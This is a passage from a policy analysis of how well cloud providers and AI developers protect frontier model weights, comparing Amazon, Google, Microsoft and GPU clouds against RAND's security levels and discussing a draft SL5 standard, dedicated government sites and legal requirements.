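| SL4: one or two people alone can't reach the servers | Unpublished | Partly | Unpublished | Unpublished | Partly |
| SL4: hardware cap on outgoing traffic | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
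| SL5: no exceptions to the rules in an emergency | Met | Unmet | Unmet | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| SL5: nobody works at the servers alone | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |

Amazon's marks for SL3 rest on its published design and on NCC Group's review of that design, which did not include tests of running servers. Google falls short on the first two rows because a few teams can still get an approved shell and offline lockout keys exist. It falls short on the third because a change needs only one reviewer besides its author, and some services allow an emergency override. Microsoft's engineers have no permanent rights, but an approved engineer can get administrative control of a host, and RAND calls for preventing even authorised people from reading the weights directly. Microsoft rescreens its engineers every two years, not every six months as RAND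 recommends.

The two GPU cloud columns cover many companies with different access controls. CoreWeave's staff must request access each time, while another provider had a key that opened every server in a cluster. On bare metal, security depends heavily on who holds the passwords to the baseboard management controllers (BMCs), and providers often don't say who does. Tenants of some GPU clouds, such as Lambda, can pay for a closed room, which the three hyperscalers' standard services don't include.

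The row on emergencies shows the clearest difference between Amazon and Google. RAND's SL5 prioritizes the security of the weights over uptime so strongly that staff may not break a rule even during an outage. NCC Group found no emergency procedure for bypassing Amazon's limits on operators, whereas Google has one and rehearses it.

On staff access alone, Amazon's design fits SL3, and Google's comes close. Microsoft's arrangement and most managed GPU clusters fit SL2 better, because a single approved person may still be able to copy the weights. Bare metal could support SL3 if the tenant also controls the BMCs and firmware. None of them supports SL4 today, because the confidential computing they offer doesn't resist physical attack and no provider has published a hardware cap.

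### Why passing the login rows does not earn a level

A security level describes the whole system, including the developer. Suppose an AI company rents Nitro servers, but its researchers keep copies of the weights on their laptops. Nobody at Amazon can log in to the hosts, yet the system fails SL2, which allows weights only on servers. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) said that developers still sometimes stored weights on researchers' laptops.

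SL3 also requires more of the host than limits on who can log in. RAND gives the example of using AWS GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for US government work, instead of the standard AWS network, and says the tenant must not share machines with other organisations. A developer that rents whole GPU servers in an ordinary Amazon region meets the condition on sharing machines but not the one on the network.

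RAND also asks for independent layers of defence, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others have failed. A thief who controlled Amazon's release pipeline could probably defeat its signed software, protected storage keys and lack of administrator logins with one update, so these may not count as independent layers. Confidential computing, with the encryption key held by the tenant, is more independent, provided that the key server checks a report signed by the chipmaker. Combining it with Amazon's design would protect a tenant better than either would alone.

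### The case that removing logins is the costly step

Much of SL3 is fairly easy to put in place. Within months, a company can hire guards, screen its staff, issue hardware keys and pay outside experts to attack its systems. Removing administrators' logins is harder because the provider must redesign how it runs and repairs every server. Amazon had to build the Nitro System to do this.

That work makes other measures easier. Operators who can't read the weights don't count towards RAND's limits on people with access, and unusual activity is easier to spot because fewer kinds of activity are legitimate. RAND names aggressive reduction of the attack surface as the main theme of SL3. At SL4, it no longer trusts software alone for the most important protections and calls for building them into hardware, as Amazon has done with the Nitro Cards. On this view, a provider that keeps administrative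 logins may pass an audit but will have to rebuild its hosts before it can reach much higher security levels.

The argument holds for a large provider aiming at SL3, but a GPU cloud can spend less by keeping its administrator logins and offering confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid found that this reduced output by 1 to 3% on well-configured servers, a loss that costs far less than designing new hardware. A tenant on bare metal can also remove most of the logins itself.

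The argument is weaker for SL4, because the hardest remaining measures have little to do with logins. RAND calls for a security team of about 100 people, separate rooms, data-rate limits built into the cables, and processors that protect their contents from someone who opens the server. A provider can pay for the first three, but no commercial AI chip offers that protection, so even a provider with no logins would have to wait for chipmakers to add it.

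### What the draft SL5 standard adds

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. The *SL5 Standard* by Thiergart and colleagues sets out what a developer would have to build to reach it. Their non-profit task force, which works with security staff from AI developers, data centre companies and government, published version 0.1 in March 2026 and updated it on 4 June (SL5 Task Force, 2026). The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The first version therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

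The attacker in this standard has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion, and years to spend on one target. To defend against this attacker, Thiergart and colleagues propose a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights stay in smaller isolated areas within that network, called weight enclaves, each in a single building. Only systems that need the weights, such as those that train and run the model, operate in the enclaves.

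Nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave. All code must pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature before it enters, and the AI chips check the signature before they run it. Amazon's rule against logins covers its own operators, but the ban on interactive code also covers the developer's researchers, who would probably miss that access more. Experiments that AI models write and run take place on confined machines outside the enclaves.

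Even if every operation must be signed, a compromised host could run a series of approved operations that are harmless individually but together leak the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the chip's firmware check that operations run in an approved order. Developers could also merge the operations into larger programs and verify that no program leaks data, alone or in combination with others.

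Any operation on the weights needs two people, and at least one must be a custodian from the highest of five vetting tiers. The tiers differ in how closely the company examines and monitors people:

- Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. The company screens the lowest tier again every 18 months and the highest every 13.
- From the third tier up, staff report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs.
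- The top two tiers also go through interviews, which the company checks against their references.
- Custodians accept intensive monitoring and restrictions on what they do after they leave.

The draft is less strict about repeat screening than RAND's SL3, which calls for it every six months, and relies more on monitoring between checks.

Two custodians must be present in any room where someone could reach protected material, and a custodian must escort everyone else, including repair technicians. That would be expensive at a large site. If there were 20 repairs a day and each took an hour at the rack, supervising them would take 40 hours of custodians' time, or five full shifts. Better automatic diagnosis would reduce both this cost and the risk.

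A physical limit on outgoing traffic is the last defence. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify the limit, but RAND's SL5 allows 50 GB a month to leave an isolated network. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model would take 20 months. To stay within such a limit, a developer could delete the model's long internal reasoning and send out only the answer. Larger transfers would travel on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

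Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the draft. They doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to stop a state, because it can use only sources lawfully open to private firms. Laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely it can monitor staff, and the task force has not settled how to screen people who aren't US citizens. The developer's own security chief would certify the buildings, which may provide less assurance than government approval. Current AI chips also lack several required protections, and chips that have them may not arrive in time.

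### The case for dedicated sites and vetted staff

If SL5 needs isolated buildings and custodians at the racks, it may matter little which cloud company runs the servers. Sella Nevo, who helped write the RAND levels, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier AI system and defend it against the most capable states. He proposed that the US government build and own data centres that could do both, and run them jointly with companies, as it does its national laboratories. They would cost tens of billions of dollars, and only vetted people needed to run them could enter.

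Nevo would start with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them from scratch. These sites could also take in a model that its developer trained elsewhere and then found to be dangerous enough to need the protection.

Thiergart agrees that SL5, unlike the lower levels, requires industry and government to work together, but points out practical obstacles. US security clearances take too long for AI companies, many of their technical staff aren't US citizens, and few of their engineers would move to a remote desert data centre. The draft standard therefore allows offices in cities such as San Francisco to join the isolated network if they meet the same building rules.

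She also asked whether a developer could run its model for customers under SL5. The draft covers only models that the developer uses internally, on a network that the public can't reach. A company that sells access to its models may therefore be able to apply SL5 to its next model but not to the one it currently sells.

RAND describes a device that would make the security of AI weights depend less on the building's physical security. It would hold the weights, accept prompts and return answers, so developers could serve customers from it. A tamper-proof case would protect it from the people around it. Banks and certificate authorities keep their most valuable keys in similar hardware, which can use a key but has no function for revealing it. RAND knew of no working example for AI in 2024, and still required guards and supervision alongside such a device.

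The case for dedicated sites is strong as long as no such device exists, because the SL5 measures are incompatible with a shared data centre. The case for government ownership is weaker, because a private company can build a shielded room and post armed guards. It needs the government mainly to vet people, warn it about foreign spies, and provide testers who can attack as a state would.

### What developers and laws require of providers

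Developers don't publish their security levels. On 30 May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might have started on SL4, and that some were much lower. This was a personal estimate, and developers may have progressed since. If it was roughly right, most developers were approaching the level at which the risk from the provider's staff begins to matter.

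According to Anthropic's summary of its safety practices, updated in July 2026, companies that host its data or infrastructure accept extra contract terms. They must keep a documented security programme, undergo independent audits and hold recognised certifications. A GPU cloud could probably meet these requirements with a SOC 2 report, which sets no limit on staff with root access. The terms are closer to RAND's SL2, which calls for developers to review their suppliers' security, than to SL3, which calls for suppliers to match the developer's own. Anthropic's contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft may well be stricter, but the companies haven't published them.

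Nevo criticized OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks as they stood in 2025. For models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, DeepMind planned only SL2, which would not protect against insiders. By Nevo's reading, OpenAI committed to no specific security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

The law puts its duties on the developer. Anthropic complies with California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, through its Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes how the company protects its weights. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers who sign must state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders. Neither SB 53 nor the code sets rules for cloud providers on who may log in to a host, so a developer has to pass its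 duty on by contract, which a small developer may not have the bargaining power to do.

Nevo doubts that competition will fill the gap. A developer bears only part of the harm if someone steals its model, and one that spends heavily on security can fall behind rivals that don't. Thiergart suggests that governments offer cheaper power, or exemptions from building rules, to companies that reach a given security level. These incentives could influence cloud providers directly, since they also build data centres and pay for power.
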